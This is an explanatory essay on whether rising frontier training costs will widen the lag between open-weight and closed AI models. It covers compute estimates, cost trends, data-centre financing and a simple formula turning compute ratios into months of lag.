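# Will rising training costs widen the gap between open and closed AI models?

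## The argument and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use it only through that company's service. Most models of both kinds are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. So far, the best closed models have been some months ahead of the best open-weight ones. A common argument is that this lead has to grow because training the best models costs several times more each year, only a few companies can afford this, and those companies keep their models closed.

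The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them has a working model, but not the means to make another. A model can therefore be "open-weight" without being "open source". The standard definition of open source requires a data recipe, and none of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. A rival who wants to learn how the developer made the model will miss the recipe, but a company that only wants to run the model on its own machines hardly needs it.

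The frontier means the most capable models that the public can use on a given date. Laboratories often have stronger models in-house, so comparisons at the frontier cover only released models.

### What training is, and what more of it buys

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make well-graded attempts more likely. For years this was a cheap final step. In December 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek still considered it notable that its budget for the stages after pretraining exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2*,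 2025).

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Most cost estimates refer to this run, which excludes trial runs, failed attempts and the computing used to generate training data. R&D compute includes all of these plus the final run. Most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Two developers whose final runs cost the same can therefore spend very different amounts overall.

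The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The usual estimate for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, a closed model that R1 came close to on some tests, is 4 × 10²⁵. With these estimates, the compute ratio, meaning closed compute divided by open-weight compute, would be ten.

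More compute pays for a larger model, more text or more attempts in reinforcement learning, and all of these have tended to help. In pretraining the relation is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. The avoidable part of the prediction error, L, falls as a power of compute:

L = A × C^(−α)

A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments, with α between 0 and 1. The smaller α is, the more compute it takes to reduce the error by a given proportion. Using values from a well-known 2022 study, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute. The effect of an extra billion dollars therefore depends on how much was already being spent, which is why the argument about open-weight models depends on ratios.

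*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence that the same holds for finished products. It relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the differences across all 809 models. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into score. Compute is therefore close to decisive for building the very best model, but much less so for building a good one. These findings are limited because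 the data stop in early 2025 and the compute figures come from the six-times formula, which largely leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Lag and score gap

"The gap" between open-weight and closed models can mean a distance in time or a distance in points. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in benchmark points between the best model of each kind on one date. An invented example shows how far they can part company:

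| Pace of closed models | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 6 months | 5 points |
| 20 points a year | 6 months | 10 points |

The open-weight developers in the second row follow exactly as closely as those in the first, even though the gap in points has doubled.

Both measures have been calculated for real models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, on an index built for comparisons over time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 points and the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337. A closed model had reached that lower level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then, so the lag depends a good deal on the day it is measured. Averages are steadier. As of May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January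 at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The lag also differs by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags including 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. Nathan Lambert (2026), who expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up", therefore complains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which capabilities the models cover.

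Whether the gap closes can also depend on whether the score has an upper limit. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a developer with a limited budget will end up with models that perform almost as well as those of a developer that scales exponentially faster, because returns to compute diminish. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, have since narrowed the claim. They prove that the difference must eventually vanish on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, but may persist on a score without one. In their example, a software engineer who wants the AI to get tasks of a fixed length right will, after some years, barely notice which model is running, while one who wants it to handle the longest task it can will continue to notice the difference.

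Fogelson and colleagues add that even a difference that is bound to vanish grows at first, possibly for a long time. In their set-up, the lag only grows, because the slower developer takes longer and longer to reach each level of compute that the faster one has passed. The models could therefore be converging while the followers fall further behind in time every year. The argument about training costs concerns the lag, so differences in points must be converted into time before they count as evidence for or against it.

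### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs three premises.

1. Staying at the frontier takes spending that rises several-fold a year.
2. Developers who release their weights cannot or will not raise their spending as fast, so the compute ratio grows.
3. Better methods and copying do not offset the growing ratio.

Conclusion: the lag grows.

The first premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion, though people often argue as if it did. Suppose a closed developer spends $1 billion this year, an open-weight developer spends $100 million, and both pay the same price for computing. If both triple their spending every year, then after three years they spend $27 billion and $2.7 billion. Spending has grown 27-fold, but the ratio is still ten. If the open-weight developer only doubles its spending each year, it reaches $800 million and the ratio rises to about 34. The ratio rises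 only because the open-weight developer's spending grows more slowly. A faster rise that everyone matches might even shorten the lag, since the follower would reach the leader's current budget sooner.

Rising costs do make the second premise more believable, because plenty of companies can find $100 million but far fewer can find $2.7 billion. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that costs would grow 2.4-fold a year and warned that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay. But a rich company or government can still choose to publish its model's weights, so the frontier could have few developers and still include an open-weight model.

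"Cannot or will not" covers two cases. A developer that cannot keep up lacks money or chips. Free releases attract users quickly but bring in less cash than closed systems, according to an AFP report in The Standard in January 2026. American export controls also keep the most advanced Nvidia chips from Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models. A developer that will not keep up has the money but decides that its best model is too valuable to give away. The compute ratio jumps in that case too, because the leading open-weight developer is then one with less money.

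One argument against this premise comes from Lambert, who writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that training a strong model near the frontier costs relatively little compared with running one for large numbers of users. He expects that if the United States banned large open models, another state would train and release them anyway. His claim is about models near the frontier, however, and how near they can stay on a small budget is the point in dispute.

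The third premise concerns effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Efficiency has improved fast. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024. But shared advances can't close the gap for developers with fewer chips. In the set-up of Fogelson and colleagues, better hardware and better algorithms multiply every developer's effective compute by the same factors each year, while the frontier developer's growing investment multiplies only its own. The shared factors cancel in the ratio of the frontier developer's effective compute to another developer's, so the ratio grows at the same rate as the frontier developer's investment.

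Only a gain that helps the follower more than the leader can reduce the ratio. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the obvious candidate because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho guesses that it makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage, but probably not all of it.

### Who has made the case

Hardly anyone has defended every step of the argument. Mertens and colleagues come close when they write that developers without access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier, but they group developers by compute rather than by whether they publish weights. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the ratio has not changed much so far, but thinks it may widen as American companies build larger data centres.

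Some of the plainest statements have come from people who build open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* opens with the observation that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". DeepSeek's researchers blame too little compute after pretraining, an inefficient way of handling long texts, and weak performance as agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They then present a model meant to fix these problems and report that one variant of it equals Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their diagnosis also helps promote their model, which is a reason to discount it somewhat.

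The most widely repeated remark came from Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. On 10 January 2026, at a summit in Beijing that Zhipu co-hosted, he warned against the excitement over recent Chinese open releases, saying that "our gap might still be widening", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The remark supports the argument less than it seems to, because Tang was comparing China with the United States and did not mention training costs. His reason was that American models are mostly closed. He probably meant that open releases make China look closer to the United States than it is, because nobody outside the American companies can see what they are holding back. He continued to support openness, and by July he was arguing that frontier AI should be open to all, as Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder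 makes the case for open frontier AI*.

Another speaker at the summit, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, did talk about compute. He said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and that American companies put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while his own side used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments. His first-hand account supports the second premise on the size of the ratio, but he did not say that the ratio was growing. Lin put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The speakers may also have been lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, as one analyst suggested to Semafor in *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

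Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, arguing that open models catch up in half the time with each new era of language models. They identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, they say, a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, and then others work out what it did and copy it. They ran benchmarks typical of each era and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model. Matching OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in September 2024, took 8.5 months. Matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they say began the agentic era, took 4.8 months.

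If that is right, copying has more than made up for any change in the compute ratio, and the third premise is false. But the trend is based on three eras and depends on where Cloutier and colleagues chose to begin each one. An open model that matches the model that began an era may also still be well behind the best closed model available that day. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although they say the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

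## What frontier training costs and how fast the bill grows

The first premise is that staying at the frontier takes spending that rises several-fold a year. Checking this requires deciding which spending to count, because "the cost of a model" can mean at least four different sums, the largest nearly a thousand times the smallest.

### Four sums under one name

The smallest is the amortised cost of the final training run: the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. For OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues put it at about $40 million. Buying the hardware took about $800 million. The figures are so far apart because the chips are still worth most of their price when the run ends. In this cost model, hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips come onto the market. For a cluster in constant use, the formula comes down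 to

cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

The factor is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because the formula uses the initial rate of loss for the whole period. A three-month run on $1 billion of hardware therefore costs about $80 million, excluding electricity.

R&D compute includes the final training run and all the computing that leads up to it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

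A company's total compute bill also includes inference, the computing that serves customers. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's capacity that year went to R&D and half to inference.

The cost of building a data centre is separate from the cost of training a model, since one site can train many models and also serve customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the construction cost at $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site.

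A competitor can avoid the construction bill by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of the hardware they use. Renting costs more in the long run. When Cottier and colleagues repeated their calculation with cloud prices, training costs were about twice as high on average. Doubling a $40 million training cost gives $80 million, which is still only a tenth of the $800 million construction bill.

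Inference is also expensive, but customers pay for it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on inference. A newcomer with few customers has a small inference bill.

R&D compute is therefore the cost that does most to keep competitors out. A developer has to pay for it before the model earns anything, and renting the chips only spreads out the payments. This compute includes the final training run, which no developer can skip, and experiments, which a follower may be able to reduce by learning from the leaders which ideas work.

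Renting is also a harder way to enter the market at the largest scale. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, Amazon $100 billion over a decade and Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, $63 billion by 2027, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). A company renting at this scale has to convince suppliers that it will still be able to pay in five years, even though it may never buy chips itself.

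### The 2024 estimates and the billion-dollar forecast

Few concrete estimates of training costs were public when Cottier and colleagues began their study. They selected models released since late 2015 from Epoch AI's database, keeping those that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the results, covers 45 such models. A later version of the full paper covers 41 and finds the same rate of cost growth.

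For each model, the researchers worked out which chips the developer had used and for how many hours, then looked up the chips' prices in 142 records covering 24 types of hardware. Google had never sold its own AI chips, called TPUs, so the researchers estimated what a TPU costs to make and what a comparable Nvidia chip would have cost to buy, and took a value in between.

The amortised cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate based on cloud prices was 2.5-fold. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are uncertain, raised the rate to about 3-fold, so the 2.4-fold estimate may be somewhat low.

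AI chips made up 44% of the cost of an average final run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total development cost, including experiments and people, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Research staff, including their company shares, accounted for 29–49% of this total, hardware for 47–64% and energy for only 2–6%.

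These development figures rest on a weak assumption. To estimate all the computing behind a model, the researchers multiplied the final run by 1.2 to 4, a range based on what was known about a few older models. This raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million. Denain and Wu's figures imply a factor of about ten for OpenAI in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because their figures cover everything the company did that year, not just the work behind one model. Still, experiments probably cost a good deal more than the 2024 study allowed for.

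The forecast extrapolated from GPT-4, which cost $40 million in March 2023. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that same year. OpenAI, at least, did not spend that much. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs for all its released models combined.

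2027 is a month away, and no public estimate of a training run's cost has reached $1 billion. The highest in Epoch AI's cost table is $500 million, for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) released in July 2025. The trend line was at about $300 million that month, so Grok 4 cost more than the trend predicted. A year later the trend had passed $700 million, but the highest estimate had not risen much. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

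The forecast may still be right, because a billion-dollar run may well have taken place without anyone outside the company being able to estimate its cost. Epoch AI has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, and the leading developers could easily have afforded a run twice as expensive as Grok 4's.

Another possible explanation is that final runs have grown more slowly than budgets. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes laboratories using large amounts of computing for experiments, to be sure of their methods before committing to a long pretraining run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of committing too early. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

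### Rates that fit together

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it updated in November 2026, has training compute for frontier language models growing 5-fold a year since 2020 and training costs growing 3.5-fold. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If these figures are right, growth in spending multiplied by growth in what a dollar buys should equal growth in compute:

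3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The figures agree, but this is only a rough check, since the rates cover different periods and *Trends in AI* does not explain how it arrived at 3.5. Epoch AI's cost table still comes with the older rate of 2.4. But 2.4 × 1.49 is about 3.6, which is below the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for the growth of compute, so the newer rate fits the recent period better. The older rate describes a trend that goes back to 2016. Over three years, costs rise 14-fold at the older rate and 43-fold at the newer one.

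A separate analysis by Epoch AI breaks the growth of training compute into three sources. By its median estimates, each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Training cost depends mainly on the number of chips and the hours they run, so these estimates suggest that it rose by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.69 × 1.53), close to what Cottier and colleagues found from prices.

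### What the closed developers spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Much of the rise is recent. Press reports put Anthropic's spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

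These sums include inference, so they aren't a direct measure of the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and serving the new customers takes computing power. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion goes to R&D, as in 2025, its R&D compute will come to about $25 billion in 2026, up from $5 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year, much slower than growth in the total bill. This estimate is rough because the half is a guess, and a shift of a few percentage points would change the result, but it suggests that headline budgets exaggerate how fast the cost of staying at the frontier rises.

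Only a small part of R&D compute goes into final training runs. Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu compare them with OpenAI. The last column in the table is the product of the two before it.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
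| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as the two Chinese companies on final training runs, and 23 to 35 times as much on R&D compute. Comparing models by the cost of their final runs therefore tends to understate the gap between developers.

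A follower can skip experiments that the leaders have already done, so one would expect it to put a larger share of its computing budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai hardly does. Even MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

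No figure is available for how much of Anthropic's R&D compute spending went to final training runs. Epoch AI uses the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025 as its figure for the company's total R&D compute. If final runs made up the same share as at OpenAI, they cost Anthropic about $400 million that year. R&D compute and inference together made up about 70% of Anthropic's total expenses, and staff and everything else made up the rest.

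### Gigawatt sites

The largest AI data centres now draw almost a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. In the 2024 summary, Cottier and colleagues estimated that training Gemini Ultra took 35 megawatts and extrapolated to gigawatt-scale supercomputers by 2029, but construction has moved faster than that.

A typical site costs $38 billion up front, mostly for servers, and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, which assumes a site owned by a big American cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. The annual total rises to $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The up-front figure is also approximate. Another Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or nearer $30 billion per gigawatt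 of all the power the facility draws.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest site in September 2024, Colossus 1, had 100,000. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 is far bigger than any publicly documented training run has needed. If it ran at 30% of its chips' peak speed, it could repeat the whole training computation of Grok 4, the largest known run, in about two weeks.

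Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025. So a developer can reach the frontier using someone else's data center, even a direct competitor's, though perhaps at a steep price.

Meta's planned Hyperion data center should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times Colossus 2's 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The increase from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would take 14 months, a doubling time of nearly 11 months. This is some evidence that growth at individual sites is slowing, although a site not yet identified could become the largest before Hyperion does.

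Gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years to build. A company that decided to build one in December 2026 could use it in early 2029, so supply for the next two years depends mostly on projects already under way. Renting is quicker, but the hourly price of an AI chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking more capacity.

### Whether the growth can last

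The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about 4-fold a year, faster than the world's, so its share of the total has been rising.

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, so for now their computing can grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

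In the same example, the two leaders start with 20 out of 100 units of computing and the rest of the world has 80. A year later the leaders have 80 out of 300, and the rest have 220, which is only 2.75 times what they had before. The ratio between the leaders and the rest has risen by about 45%. "The rest" includes Google, Meta and many companies that train no language models, so this is not the compute ratio between closed and open-weight developers. But open-weight developers have to get their chips from that remainder. As long as the leaders' computing grows faster than chip production, the average competitor must lose ground to them, and an open-weight developer has to add computing faster than average to keep up.

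This growth can't continue for very long. Once the leaders use most of the world's AI computing, their use can grow only as fast as the supply. Growing 4-fold a year would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

#### The length of a run

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, but this is only worthwhile up to a point. Because chips and methods keep improving, a developer that starts a run later can overtake one that started earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach that length around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

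A short calculation gives nearly the same limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and has to settle on its chips and methods when training begins. Each extra month of training adds computing time but means starting with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length d is worth

d × e^(−g × d)

which is greatest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year, and d is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

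Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs can't get any longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers buy or rent more chips to compensate. This limit hurts developers with fewer chips more than the leader. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would have to train ten times as long to match its compute. If the leader already trains for several months, that would take years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

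#### Who pays for the buildings

A few very large technology companies, known as hyperscalers, provide most of the money for data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

Their income has not kept up. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23%. It extrapolated that spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter, leaving no free cash flow, the cash that remains after investment. The results for that quarter were broadly in line with this projection. According to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, free cash flow was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion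 at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The four had a combined shortfall of about $26 billion, even without Oracle.

Free cash flow turned negative at two of the companies earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines implied. Alphabet's was due to do so in early 2027, but Fortune (2026) reported that it turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since the company went public in 2004. Meta's turned negative a year ahead of its trend. One-off events explain part of this. For example, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union in the third quarter. Such events also made Microsoft's figures look better, because its suppliers delivered some capacity late.

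Investors have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on 29 October, and Meta's also dropped after a report that looked pretty strong at first glance, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). The companies remain profitable and can borrow, but they can no longer pay for growth of 70% a year out of their own income.

Analysts don't expect hyperscalers to keep increasing their spending by 70% a year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecast spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending grew 70% a year and computing power per dollar rose 1.49-fold, the computing power added each year would grow about 2.5-fold, in line with recent chip sales. With flat spending, it would grow only 1.5-fold. The leading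 AI developers could grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the new computing power, but 4-fold annual growth would end within a few years.

#### Borrowing against future revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is not the immediate limit, using Anthropic as its example. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Outside investors have since committed nearly that much in loans.

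The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support, which is also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

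The example shows that investors will lend enormous sums to a company with little history of steady income, but not that they would do so on Anthropic's credit alone, since Broadcom supported $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Broadcom and Google accept the risk because they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. But Google's parent company is now spending more cash than it earns, and if demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic's ability to pay and its guarantors' willingness to back the next loan could weaken at the same time. Still, Broadcom and two of the lenders present the deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, so Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right for the next two years.

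Loans of this kind favour companies with fast-growing revenue and a supplier willing to vouch for them. A developer that gives its weights away will usually find it harder to promise lenders five years of payments.

#### Pacing by agreement or law

Shortages of chips and cash would slow the biggest spenders first. A developer with an R&D budget of $200 million doesn't depend on the industry investing another trillion dollars. If the leaders' growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year while smaller developers kept tripling their budgets, the ratio of the leaders' compute to that of smaller developers would shrink even as everyone's costs rose.

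The late-2026 proposals to pace frontier development could have a similar effect by choice, depending on whom they bind. A limit on only the most advanced models would hold back the closed developers and give the others time to catch up. Rules that applied to every large training run, or that required costly safeguards before release, would also burden open-weight developers, perhaps more heavily, because they cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

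## How a difference in compute becomes a lag in months

How many months closed developers are ahead of their open-weight competitors depends on both their compute advantage and how fast the frontier moves. A tenfold compute advantage amounts to fewer months when the frontier moves quickly, because the frontier was at the competitors' level more recently.

A simple calculation can illustrate how a difference in compute becomes a lag in months, but it is not a forecast. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that everything grows at a steady rate, and neither assumption is quite true.

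### Deriving the lag

Suppose the leading closed developer's training compute grows g-fold a year, and better methods make each operation a times as productive every year. If the leader starts with C₀, its effective compute after t years is

F(t) = C₀ × (g × a)^t

An open-weight developer has 1/R of the leader's compute on the same date, where R is the compute ratio. It learns about new methods d years late, so its methods are a^d times less efficient. But it can also copy from the leader, mainly through distillation, which multiplies its efficiency by a factor E that the leader doesn't get. Its effective compute is

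O(t) = F(t) × E / (R × a^d)

The lag L is the number of years one has to go back to find the leader at this level. Going back L years divides the leader's effective compute by (g × a)^L, so L has to satisfy (g × a)^L = R × a^d / E. Taking logarithms gives

L = [ln(R/E) + d × ln a] / ln(g × a)

Neither C₀ nor t appears in the result, so if R, E and d stay the same, the lag is the same whether the leader's training run costs $100 million or $10 billion. Rising costs change the lag only if they change R, E or d, most obviously R.

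This example uses g = 5, Epoch AI's figure for the growth of frontier training compute, and a = 3, a common estimate for methods.

| Compute ratio (R) | Gain from copying (E) | Delay in methods (d) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (none) | none | about 10 months |
| 10 | 3 | none | about 5 months |
| 30 | 3 | none | about 10 months |
| 10 | 3 | 3 months | about 6.5 months |

The lag depends only on R/E, so tripling the compute ratio R exactly cancels a threefold gain E from copying. The lag also grows slowly, because it is logarithmic. A tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 10 months, and a hundredfold one would mean 20.

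The three-month delay in the last row is a plausible minimum. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that a developer who understood a closed model's innovations on the day of its release would still need a new training run, which might take three months. The delay adds only about five weeks to the lag, because it holds back the follower's methods but not the growth of its compute.

The formula can also be used to estimate E from a measured lag. If the lag is 4 months, roughly what Epoch AI measured in early 2026, and R is 10, then E has to be about 4. That is close to Ho's guess that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. But it is hardly independent evidence that copying works so well, because E also includes the effects of everything the model leaves out, including good engineering, tuning for benchmarks and any error in R. Denain and Wu's comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese companies suggests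 a ratio nearer 30 for R&D compute. With R = 30, a 4-month lag requires E to be about 12, which is more than Ho thinks copying can provide.

### How fast methods improve

The input a is probably the hardest to estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once reinforcement learning and other later stages are included. His 80% interval is 2-fold to 50-fold, and he adds that his guess might change from day to day.

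The next table shows what this uncertainty does to the lag, with R = 10 and no delay.

| Improvement in methods per year (a) | Lag if E = 3 | E implied by a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 months | 4.6 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 months | 4.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 months | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | 2.6 months | 1.6 |

A 25-fold range in *a* changes the lag by a factor of about 2.4. That's tolerable for an illustration, but it makes the formula a poor way to measure how much open-weight developers gain from copying.

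Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models with similar capability and different training compute. Their estimates ran from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and they consider the method quite unreliable. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to an implausible gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

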